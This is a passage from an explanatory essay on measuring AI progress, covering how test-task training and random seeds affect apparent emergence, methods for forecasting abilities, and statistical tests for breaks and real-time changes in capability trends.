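Developers can also shift the threshold at which an ability appears by training a model on the kind of task in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) distinguishes this from cheating, because the model is trained on similar questions, not the ones in the test.

Researchers compared 56 models on MMLU and GSM8K. For the same training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then gave every model the same extra training, or finetuning, on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Finetuning only some copies of the older models recreated the gaps, at about 9 points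 on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K.

Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain newer models' advantage on MMLU. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, where a model scores each possible answer separately. They did better than older models when the questions listed the options together, as MMLU does.

The same adjustment weakens emergence. As models train more on the task, the jump gradually disappears and much smaller models start to score better than random guessing. This happens even on MMLU, where changing the metric had not been enough to remove the jump.

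The newer models' advantage on these two benchmarks came mostly from practice, although someone who saw their scores in early 2024 could reasonably have concluded that developers had learned to get much more out of each unit of compute. The practice may still have made the models more useful, because people want maths problems solved. And equal scores after heavy practice don't prove that the older models were equally good at tasks nobody had practised.

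### The same model trained many times

Most scaling curves plot one training run per model size. Zhao and colleagues instead trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which determines random choices such as the starting weights and the order of the training data.

In the main experiment, researchers trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, successes and failures. As model size increased, the share of successful runs and the average score mostly rose gradually, but the most common score jumped once successes outnumbered failures.

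In the invented example below, a failed run scores 2% and a successful one scores 80%. Each lab trains one model per size.

| Model size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | 2% | 2% | 80% |
| 3 | 50% | 41% | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 80% | 64% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 95% | 76% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

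The average never rises by more than 23 points between sizes, yet labs A and B both see a jump of 78 points. They would disagree about where the threshold is, and lab C would see the ability appear, vanish and return. With these chances of success, a lab has a 72% chance of seeing a single clean jump. The real experiments produced the same variety. In a counting task, one seed gave a sharp jump and another gave nearly steady growth. (A seed produces unrelated starting weights at different sizes, so every point on such a curve is a fresh draw.)

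The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues rescored the addition models with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token of each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them.

The experiments also found a real threshold, with highly successful addition runs appearing suddenly once the models had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. This minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded, so somebody who did only one run at each size would probably have overestimated it.

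Luck may also explain some cases where scores get worse before they improve, a pattern that Wei cited against the metric argument. In the counting task, the average score fell and then rose as the models got wider. The successful runs kept improving throughout, but for a while fewer runs succeeded.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 runs for each mixture, though an appendix gives 20, apparently for the larger of the two models.

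For the model with 0.5 billion parameters, the results depended on the share of MMLU questions in the mixture:

- At 5%, most runs scored close to zero.
- At 10%, one cluster scored close to zero and another scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or more.

Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so a model that scores close to zero is failing to give valid answers. The split at 10% was therefore mainly between models that had learned the answer format and models that had not, and learning the format is much easier than passing the exam. The model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format consistently at 10%.

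The clusters at 10% also appeared in the models' loss on MMLU answers, but the loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster. This complicates Du and colleagues' finding that models with the same loss perform alike. They had not compared many seeds, so their threshold may mark the point where an ability becomes likely rather than certain.

The Qwen2.5 runs only roughly approximate independent training, because they shared most of their initial weights. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch were tiny by current standards.

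Scores can also split more among larger models. In another experiment, models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both of two rules: move the main clause's auxiliary verb, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. Only the main-clause rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a grammatical question. In one set of runs, the three-layer models' scores formed a single cluster at around 70% correct. Most six-layer models got everything right, but some got everything wrong because they consistently applied the other rule.

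### What changes inside a model

Seed studies show that runs differ, but not what a successful run has learned. To find out, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. Attention heads are the parts of a model that determine which earlier tokens it uses when it processes each new one. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights it gives to those earlier tokens.

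The experiments used Pythia, an open family of models released with checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training. They covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs at each size, each using a different random seed. In one task, a model saw a string of text, then the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten did at 160 million and 410 million parameters. Models of the same size learned it at very different points in training, and larger ones learned it earlier on average.

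The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between consecutive checkpoints, which were usually 1,000 training steps apart. This probability is a continuous measure, so it should have risen gradually if the scoring rule had caused the jump in scores.

A patching test then identified what the earlier checkpoint lacked:

1. Run the prompt through the first checkpoint that gets the answer right, and record every head's attention pattern.
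2. Run it through the checkpoint before that, replace one head's pattern with the recorded one, and note how much the probability of the right answer rises. Repeat this for every head.
3. Replace the patterns of the 16 heads with the largest effects, all at once.

This brought out most of the missing ability in the earlier checkpoint. The rest of the model was therefore nearly ready, and it mainly lacked attention to the right tokens. Two of the heads had learned complementary patterns, one attending to the previous token and the other helping to copy the repeated text. The researchers found similar changes in three other tasks, including continuing a numbered list.

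Artificial tasks with a known correct pattern help explain why the learning is abrupt. In one task, each output bit depended on three of 16 input bits. The loss stayed flat for long stretches and dropped whenever the attention heads found the right inputs for another output. When the researchers pushed the heads towards the correct pattern, the model learned smoothly and almost at once. In another task, the relevant information was always in the same relative place, but models made no progress in 10,000 steps when the input was long enough. With the same help, they learned immediately. Finding the right pattern seems to be the slow step, and how long it takes depends partly on chance.

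The patching test somewhat favors a positive result, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt they then tested. The sets of important heads for different copying prompts overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% for randomly chosen heads. The probability also jumped at different times for different prompts, so an average over many prompts would rise more gradually. Baherwani and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to models above a billion parameters or to more sophisticated abilities.

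### Predicting an ability before it appears

If smaller models are nearly ready for a task, a little practice might reveal what larger ones will do without it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, turned this idea into a forecasting method. They finetuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different amounts of task data. With more data, weaker checkpoints began to beat guessing. The researchers fitted the loss E at which this happened to the number of examples D:

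E(D) = k × (log D)^a + C

where k, a and C are constants. They then extended the curve down to the handful of examples that fits in a prompt.

As a hypothetical example, suppose models start to improve at a loss of 2.10 after finetuning on 6,400 examples, and at 2.00 after finetuning on 400. If a is 1, the curve predicts that models given a five-example prompt will start to improve at a loss of 1.84. A forecaster would then expect the ability to appear without finetuning once a model reaches that loss.

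Snell and colleagues tested the method on four benchmarks, using larger models of the same family to check the predictions. All four predictions came within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the most capable of the small checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The method could predict the threshold with 4.3 times less compute than the first successful model on MMLU, 3.9 times less on GSM8K, and about half the compute on the other two benchmarks. If developers quadrupled their training compute every year, this would give them roughly six months to a year of warning.

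These were reconstructions, since the larger models already existed. The researchers also compared versions of their formula on the same four benchmarks, which may make the version they preferred look more accurate than it is. They made one real forecast, that LLaMA 2 models would begin to solve problems from APPS, a hard programming benchmark, at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check it because the largest LLaMA 2 model they had was 70 billion parameters.

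Forecasters can predict much further ahead once smaller models have started to succeed at a task, as OpenAI did with some of GPT-4's results. Even then, multiple-choice scores remain hard to predict, because the probabilities that models assign to wrong options shift as models grow, as Schaeffer and colleagues found in 2024. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that differences in how developers train their models often break trends that hold in controlled experiments.

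The most rigorous forecasts have been made for very small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer models with different random seeds and tried to predict when each would acquire induction, the ability to continue a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it. The warning sign was the formation of an attention head that attends to the previous token, like one of those in Baherwani and colleagues' copying task. This head formed a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only 50 steps' notice.

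Howe then publicly committed to the rule before training new models. The ability appeared within the predicted 300-step window in all 10 runs with a wider model and in 9 of 10 with a different artificial language. But the rule assumed a fixed delay between the head forming and the ability appearing, and it failed when Howe halved the learning rate or the batch size, which more than doubled the delay. A proportional rule, under which the ability appears at about 1.19 times the step at which the head forms, then passed a new test on five runs.

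A warning sign can also appear in models that never develop the ability. Howe built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not learn induction. All ten still formed the attention head that attends to the previous token. A rule that also required early signs of the behaviour gave no false alarms in this experiment, but designing it required understanding the mechanism. Nobody has that understanding for most of the important abilities in frontier models, and none of these studies tested a forecast registered before a large model was trained.

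### What one new model can tell an observer

A frontier developer usually has only one large model of a given design to show, so observers have to reason from that one. Suppose last year's model failed at a task and this year's larger model succeeds. If the chance of success jumped from 5% to 95%, the probability of this result is .95 × .95, or 90%. If the chance rose only from 40% to 60%, the probability is .6 × .6, or 36%. The diagnosticity is the ratio of the two, 2.5, and somebody who thought the two explanations equally likely should move to 71% for the jump. If the developer had trained five models of each size, and all the smaller ones had failed and all the larger ones had succeeded, the diagnosticity would be about 99.

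A failed training run is weak evidence about what models of that size can learn. After one failed run, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of success is still 95%, and after ten it is 26%. A run with another seed might succeed, or the same model might succeed after some finetuning, so an observer who concludes from one failure that the ability is far off has probably overreacted.

Success is much stronger evidence about the model itself. A model that passes on enough fresh questions has the ability, however lucky its training run was, and its developer can copy the model as often as they like. Luck matters for estimating how fast the field is moving, and it matters more for a single ability than for a broad index. If a model has an independent 50% chance of acquiring each of 40 abilities, the share it acquires has a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Abilities that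 rely on the same attention heads would not be independent, so the real variation could be larger.

Nobody knows how much the random seed matters in frontier models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared five seeds at each of five Pythia sizes. Late in training, next-token predictions grew more alike across seeds in the larger models but not in the smallest ones. This suggests that the seed matters less in larger models. But on rare tokens, predictions ended up less alike than when training began, and an ability that models can barely manage may be more like predicting a rare token than a common one.

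The closest substitute for a second seed is often another developer's model trained with similar compute. If that model also has the ability, luck in a single training run is a less likely explanation. But both developers may have trained their models for the same test, so an observer should also check whether older models catch up after the same training.

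## Testing whether a capability trend has broken

One new model is weak evidence about the pace of a whole field compared with several years of scores. Economists have developed tests for whether the trend in such a series has changed. On most measures of AI, such tests point to faster progress since 2024, and on one recent benchmark to a sharp acceleration at the end of 2025.

### One line or two

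The simplest account of a trend is a single straight line:

score = a + b × date + error

The rival model uses two lines, one before the break and one after it, each with its own height a and slope b. It can represent a level shift, a slope change or both, unless the lines have to meet at the break, in which case it can represent only a slope change.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit proves nothing by itself. The economist Gregory Chow published a test in 1960 of whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. It compares the residual sum of squares (RSS), which adds up the squared gaps between the scores and the fitted line:

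F = [(RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / 2] / [RSS of two lines / (n − 4)]

Here n is the number of scores, 2 is the number of extra coefficients and 4 is the number of coefficients in the two-line model. Without a break, F is usually around 1, and in a large sample it exceeds 3.0 only 5% of the time.

That threshold applies only if the analyst picked the date without looking at the scores. In practice, people notice a bend in a chart and then test the date where they saw it. The sup-F test allows for this by calculating F at every possible date and comparing the largest value with a higher threshold, since the largest of many values tends to be high even without a break. Donald Andrews calculated such thresholds in 1993. For two coefficients, with the first and last 15% of the data ruled out as break dates, the 5% threshold is about 5.9. An F of 4.5 is therefore good evidence of a break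 only if the analyst fixed the date in advance.

Andrews's thresholds assume a large sample and explanatory variables that don't follow a trend. Capability charts meet neither condition, because they have few points and their explanatory variable is time. Analysts can instead simulate the threshold with a bootstrap. They fit a single line, build thousands of artificial series by adding randomly drawn errors to it, and search each one for a break. If 3% of the artificial series produce a larger F than the real data, the p-value is 3%.

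### Penalties and several breaks

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) compares models by charging for each extra parameter:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + p × ln(n)

Here p is the number of parameters, including the break date if the analyst estimated it. The model with the lower BIC is preferred. With 17 scores, each extra parameter adds 2.8 points to a model's BIC. Raising e to half the difference in BIC roughly estimates how much likelier the data are under the preferred model than under the other. This ratio is the diagnosticity of the data.

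A trend can also break more than once. If progress speeds up for a year and then slows again, a search for a single break may miss both changes. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for this in 1998. For each number of breaks, it finds the dates that minimise the RSS. It then tests one break against none, two against one, and so on, until adding another break doesn't improve the fit enough to pass a threshold. The thresholds account for having searched over many possible dates.

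The method needs a lot of data. If each segment must contain at least three of 17 scores, one break can fall in 12 places and a pair of breaks in 45. With more possible placements, it is more likely that one will fit well by chance. Splitting the data also means that each segment's slope is estimated from only a few models.

### Eight invented scores

The first series below follows a trend of three points per release, with errors of up to one point, and each of the other series changes something about that pattern. Releases are two months apart. Each fitted line must cover at least three releases, so there are three possible break dates.

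| Series | Scores of releases 1 to 8 | Largest F |
|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 101, 102, 106, 110, 111, 115, 119, 120 | 0.3 |
| Steady trend, release 6 lucky | 101, 102, 106, 110, 111, 119, 119, 120 | 8.5 |
| Growth doubles after release 5 | 101, 102, 106, 110, 111, 118, 125, 129 | 10.0 |
| Growth doubles, release 7 unlucky | 101, 102, 106, 110, 111, 118, 119, 129 | 2.2 |
| Growth doubles, last three releases dated later | 101, 102, 106, 110, 111, 118, 125, 129 | 2.3 |

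With eight scores, the ordinary 5% threshold for the F statistic is 6.9. Dividing the 5% equally among the three candidate break dates raises the threshold to 13.5, which is slightly too strict. The correct sup-F threshold lies between the two.

If one model scores four points higher by luck, that is enough for the series to pass the ordinary test for a break. The two-line fit then shows a jump after release 5 followed by a near-stall, though the underlying trend never changed. The real doubling produces an F statistic only slightly higher. The BIC doesn't separate the two cases either, since it favours a break by about 7 points in the lucky series, which implies odds of over 30 to 1, and by about 8 in the real one.

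One unlucky score is enough to hide the real doubling, and so is a different choice of dates. In the last row, the analyst dates the final three models from general release instead of preview, which moves them two, four and four months later. Such delays are realistic, as OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a break in the capability scale that later became the ECI. They fitted two lines to the record-setting models, estimated the date of the break from the data, and counted the result as an acceleration if the slope at least doubled. The best-fitting break was in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95, just below their threshold.

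A ratio of 1.95 is only slightly weaker evidence than a ratio of 2, and the threshold was a convention, not a significance test. The ratio also doesn't measure how well the lines fit. The rule often gave false positives in simulations without acceleration, and Ho and colleagues recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

Epoch AI later ran a similar analysis on 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025, of which 17 had set a record. For each of 5,000 possible break dates, it fitted two lines that met at that date. The best fit put the break at 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 ECI points a year. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

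The BIC was 50.4 for one line and 47.0 for two, which Epoch AI converts to a diagnosticity of 5.7. That would raise a 20% prior probability of a break to about 59%. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 models, two lines had the lower BIC about 80% of the time. This resampling measures how much the result depends on particular models, not how often a steady trend would look broken, which TasteVal's bootstrap, described below, does measure.

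April 2024 is an odd date for the break, because the first reasoning models came out only that September. The date is probably early because the fit requires the two lines to meet. In a fit to data from September 2026, Epoch AI gave reasoning and non-reasoning models separate lines, with slopes of 14 and 6 points a year. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already about 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that doesn't allow a jump has to bend early to make up the difference, so the April date is poor evidence that something changed before reasoning models arrived.

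The two analyses also aren't independent, because they use much the same benchmarks, models and method. New data provide a better check. The second analysis ended in December 2025, when GPT-5.2 Pro held the record at 155.1 on Epoch AI's September 2026 scale. The old pace would have raised the record to 159.2 by 9 June 2026, and the new pace to 162.7. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5.

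### Eight curves and four measures

A straight line with a break is only one way for progress to speed up. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared eight curves:

- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one break, chosen by BIC
- five smooth curves that can steepen over time, from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date

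Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured the curve's errors on all later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process. This method, called expanding-window cross-validation, penalises flexible curves that follow past noise, because they predict badly. Epoch AI chose in advance to use the average error over the next six months as its main measure.

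Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index that Epoch AI built from mathematics benchmarks. Fitting one line to reasoning models and another to all other models gave the best predictions across the three measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The conclusions held whether Epoch AI used record-setting models, all the main numbered releases from three large labs, or daily values. One of the daily versions filled in the gaps between records so that more frequent releases wouldn't by themselves look like faster progress.

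The fourth measure came from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. A single straight line fitted this measure best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't focused their training on such restricted conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a break.

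Epoch AI can't say which accelerating curve is right. Several stayed close to the best when it checked the stability of the rankings by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily versions. The windows also overlap, so they provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. The report came out less than two years after June 2024, which leaves room for fewer than four non-overlapping six-month forecasts.

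A steady trend and an accelerating one can be hard to distinguish in existing data but lead to very different forecasts. One forecaster might think the ECI has risen by a steady 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, while another thinks the pace has climbed from 12 to 16 points a year over 21 months. If their curves start and end at the same scores, they are never more than 0.9 points apart during those months, while the 90% intervals for recent record-setting models' scores are four to seven points wide. Three years later, the forecasts differ by 16 points, more than a year of progress at the steady pace.

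A curve that eventually flattens can also fit the past data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits METR's data with S-shaped curves for base models and for reasoning, and forecasts a coming plateau. These curves fit better than METR's exponential, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison isn't rigorous because the S-shaped curves have more parameters. It also measures the curves' accuracy on the same AI models used to fit them.

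### The time horizon

METR's trend is a partly separate check because it comes from METR's own tasks. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. In Epoch AI's two-line fit, the break falls in October 2024, after which the trend is 40% faster.

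When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell to about 131 days, roughly 20% faster than the old tasks had implied. The long-run estimate stayed at 196 days, partly because METR hadn't re-estimated most of the early models. Changing the tasks can therefore alter the measured pace by about half as much as the acceleration since 2023. METR (2026) describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. METR had also timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest.

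Fithian found that tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, but this uneven scale is unlikely to have created the late-2024 break. In the data Epoch AI used, GPT-4 had a horizon of about 5 minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 30 minutes in October 2024. The uneven scale therefore made progress before the break look faster than it was, which would make a later acceleration harder to see. A bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test for is more concerning. If the people METR timed on the harder tasks were more skilled, the doubling time could be wrong even though it passed every other check.

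METR's latest revision, in November 2026, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment. Steady exponential growth is a straight line on the logarithmic scale these tests use, so its continuation is not itself a further break.

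### TasteVal's break in December 2025

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The tested model proposes experiments, and a second model, the same one in every run, writes the code. Each run gets 40 hours on one graphics processor. The benchmark has eight tasks, and 24 human experts supplied the comparison scores.

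The main measure is a compute multiplier. If the best human needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model's multiplier is 2. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03 and Claude Opus 5.5's was 2.30.

The researchers tested 20 models and used the 17 that were at the frontier when released. They ran a Chow scan, calculating the F statistic at every release date with at least three models on each side. The largest value was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. They then ran the same scan on 3,000 artificial series with no break, and fewer than one in a thousand produced a value that high. The multiplier doubled every 14 months before the break (95% interval 6.6 to 54) and every 3 months after it (1.7 to 5.0).

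The same runs also show how much searching for a break date inflates F. Jaffe and Sherburn's second measure, the performance multiplier, compares final scores and ignores how quickly a model reached them. Its largest F was 7.2, also at GPT-5.2. With 17 models and a break date fixed in advance, an F of 7.2 would give a p-value of about 0.8%. The bootstrap, which accounts for the search, gave 12%, so Jaffe and Sherburn kept a single trend with a doubling time of 14.6 months.

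One measure can show a break when the other doesn't, because a small improvement in the final result can come with a large saving in compute. Between Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 1.01 to 1.14, while the compute multiplier rose from 0.84 to 2.30. The second increase matters for estimating how much research a lab can do with its hardware. But calling it a general leap in research ability would be an overreaction, because the quality of the final results shows no clear break.

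The date of the break is less certain than its existence. When the researchers resampled tasks and runs, the best-fitting break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and at GPT-5.4 in 20%, with most of the rest at nearby releases. They still found a break in 82% of cases when they left out the two newest models. When they forced the trend lines before and after the break to meet, the doubling time after the break was 2.5 months, so the faster growth doesn't depend on allowing a jump.

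The sample is still small, with only six models before the break, covering two and a half years. The bootstrap also treats each model's error as independent, although neighbouring models share developers, data and training methods. If the errors of successive models had a correlation of 0.5, the 17 models would, by a standard approximation, carry about as much information as six independent ones. The p-value of less than 0.001 is therefore probably too small, though an F of 26.5 is large enough that the break could still be significant after a sizeable correction.

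The break matters for some forecasts. When Jaffe and Sherburn put the faster rate into a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the new rate will last and applies to research at frontier labs.

### From a break in an index to a break in ability

Epoch AI warns that its three accelerating measures concentrate on mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, so they suit reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on rewards for success. Progress may have sped up less elsewhere. WeirdML isn't a clean test of this idea because its tasks are also code that a computer can score.

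TasteVal provides some evidence about less tidy work. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from the models. The multiplier fell from 0.14 to 0.057 for Claude Opus 4.5, released just before the break, and from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0, released after it. The later model's multiplier was still about nine times the earlier one's, compared with eight times under normal conditions. With only four tasks, the intervals are wide, and a computer could still score the work.

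METR's judgment tasks can't yet show whether a capability trend has broken, because that requires earlier results to compare with. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff didn't find any of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. This shows that models are still weak at designing evaluations.

A break could also come from training on benchmark-like problems, which largely explained newer models' advantage in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiments. If developers began to do much more of this training in 2024, the ECI would bend upwards even if broader ability kept improving at the same rate.

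A trend can also break for one company without breaking for the field. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

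Epoch AI's public scores suggest that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with other companies. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, then by 22 points a year until June 2026. Over the same two periods, the record across all companies rose by about 15 and then 18 points a year. Anthropic was three points behind the record in September 2025 and held it in June 2026. These rates depend heavily on the chosen start and end dates, but they suggest that the field accelerated much less than Anthropic did.

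## Detecting a change while it is happening

The tests in the previous section apply to a finished series. Somebody following AI in real time gets one result at a time, and after each one must decide whether to raise an alarm or wait for more evidence. Statisticians call this problem sequential detection. It grew out of factory inspection, where an engineer wants to know quickly that a machine has drifted but can't stop the line for every odd part. Adjusting any given rule to produce fewer false alarms lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between a real change and the alarm.

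### Adding up the surprises

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum rule, or CUSUM. Let x be how far a new result lies above the old trend, measured in standard deviations of the usual noise. The analyst keeps a running total S,

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k from every result stops ordinary noise from building up. The floor at zero stops a long run of low results from cancelling out later evidence of a change. Analysts usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

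In the invented example below, k is 0.5, h is 4 and the trend shifts upwards just before the third result. The last two columns belong to a different rule, explained below.

| Result | Deviation x | CUSUM total S | Chance of a change, if q = 5% | Chance of a change, if q = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.4 | 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 14% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 26% | 6% |
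| 5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 50% | 15% |
| 6 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 69% | 28% |
| 7 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 84% | 47% |
| 8 | 1.2 | 4.1 (alarm) | 92% | 65% |

The alarm comes at the eighth result, the sixth since the change. No single result is remarkable. The largest deviation in the series is 1.4, and noise alone would exceed that about one time in twelve.

CUSUM is closely related to Bayes' rule. If the noise follows a bell curve, x − 0.5 is the natural logarithm of a result's diagnosticity for a shift of one standard deviation. A total of 4.1 therefore means that results 3 to 8 are e^4.1, or about 60, times as likely if the shift came just before result 3 as if it never came. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because CUSUM in effect picks the start date that makes a change look most likely. The thresholds of the sup-F test correct for the same problem.

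The alarm would have come at the sixth result with h = 2 and at the seventh with h = 3. The next table gives long-run averages for k = 0.5, calculated with a standard approximation that assumes independent, bell-shaped noise.

| Threshold h | Average number of results before a false alarm | The same, at 12 results a year | Average number of results to detect a shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
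| 2 | 39 | 3 years | 4.4 |
| 3 | 119 | 10 years | 6.4 |
| 4 | 338 | 28 years | 8.3 |
| 5 | 938 | 78 years | 10.3 |

Raising h by one point delays detection by about two results and roughly triples the average time between false alarms. That trade-off is usually good, but it gets worse when someone tracks many benchmarks at once. With 20 independent benchmarks and h at 4, one of them would give a false alarm about every 17 months.

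The rule responds faster to a slope change, because the gap from the old trend keeps growing. Suppose an index rises by 15 points a year, results arrive monthly and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the pace doubles and the results follow the new trend exactly, the first five results lie 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 standard deviations above the old trend, and S reaches 5 in the fifth month.

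The same growth makes the rule vulnerable to a mistaken baseline. If the index had always risen by 18 points a year but the analyst thought the pace was 15, S would pass 4 in the fourteenth month even though the pace had not changed. An error of that size is realistic, since Ho and colleagues estimated the pace of record-setting models at 0.55 units a year on their scale, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67, or about 20% either way.

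### From a running total to a probability

CUSUM doesn't use the transition probability, q. In the early 1960s the Soviet mathematician Albert Shiryaev studied a rule that does. After each result, the analyst updates the odds that the change has already happened:

new odds = [(old odds + q) / (1 − q)] × diagnosticity of the result

The fraction allows for the possibility that the change came just before this result. The analyst raises an alarm when the probability passes a chosen level, such as 90%. The probability calculation is the one from Massey and Wu's urn task, done one ball at a time. Shiryaev proved that this alarm rule gives the shortest average delay for a given chance of a false alarm, provided the analyst knows q and both regimes.

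The last two columns of the first table apply this rule to the same eight results. If q is 5%, the probability passes 90% at the eighth result, which is also when CUSUM raises its alarm. If q is 1%, the probability reaches only 65%, so the alarm depends on the choice of base rate. CUSUM doesn't require choosing q, and in 1986 George Moustakides proved that it has the shortest worst-case delay for a given frequency of false alarms. But it still requires the analyst to know both regimes, and nobody knows in advance what faster AI progress will look like.

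Ryan Adams and David MacKay removed part of that requirement in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007). Their method gives a probability to every possible run length r, the number of results since the last change. Each new result x either extends the current run or begins a new one:

P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(r) × (1 − q) × P(x | last r results)

P(run restarts) ∝ q × the sum over all r of P(r) × P(x | last r results)

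The sign ∝ means the analyst then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The last term in each line measures how well the results of the current run predicted the new result. Suppose ten results follow a steady trend and the next three lie far above it. A run of thirteen results predicted those three badly, so it loses probability to a run of three.

The analyst needs only a broad idea of what a new regime could look like, and can use the same method to detect slowdowns and repeated changes. But the method needs enough results from the new regime to estimate its shape. Three high scores could come from a level shift, a slope change or luck, and a method that estimates each regime from scratch can't distinguish these much sooner than a person could.

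### What an alarm would be worth

Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether their rule from the previous section, which compares the slopes before and after a break, could detect a speed-up as it happened from benchmark scores alone. In a typical simulation, about 600 models appeared over ten years, each with scores on a quarter of 30 benchmarks, and progress sped up on a date the researchers chose.

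With moderate noise, the rule detected a doubled rate of progress in about two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which roughly quadrupled when noise rose from half to four times its baseline level. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The size of the speed-up made little difference, even between a doubling and an eightfold increase.

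This speed came with many false alarms. In simulations where progress never sped up, the rule still signaled an acceleration 38% of the time on average, with a range of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that progress has sped up, and the rule detects a real speed-up 90% of the time. Both figures are assumptions. The chance that an alarm is real is then

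(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.38) ≈ 21%

An alarm has a 42% chance of reflecting a real speed-up at the lowest false-alarm rate in the simulations, and a 16% chance at the highest. Under these assumptions, the absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm, because it lowers the chance of a speed-up from 10% to about 2%. A stricter rule that caught only 70% of real speed-ups but had a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise the chance that an alarm is correct to 61%.

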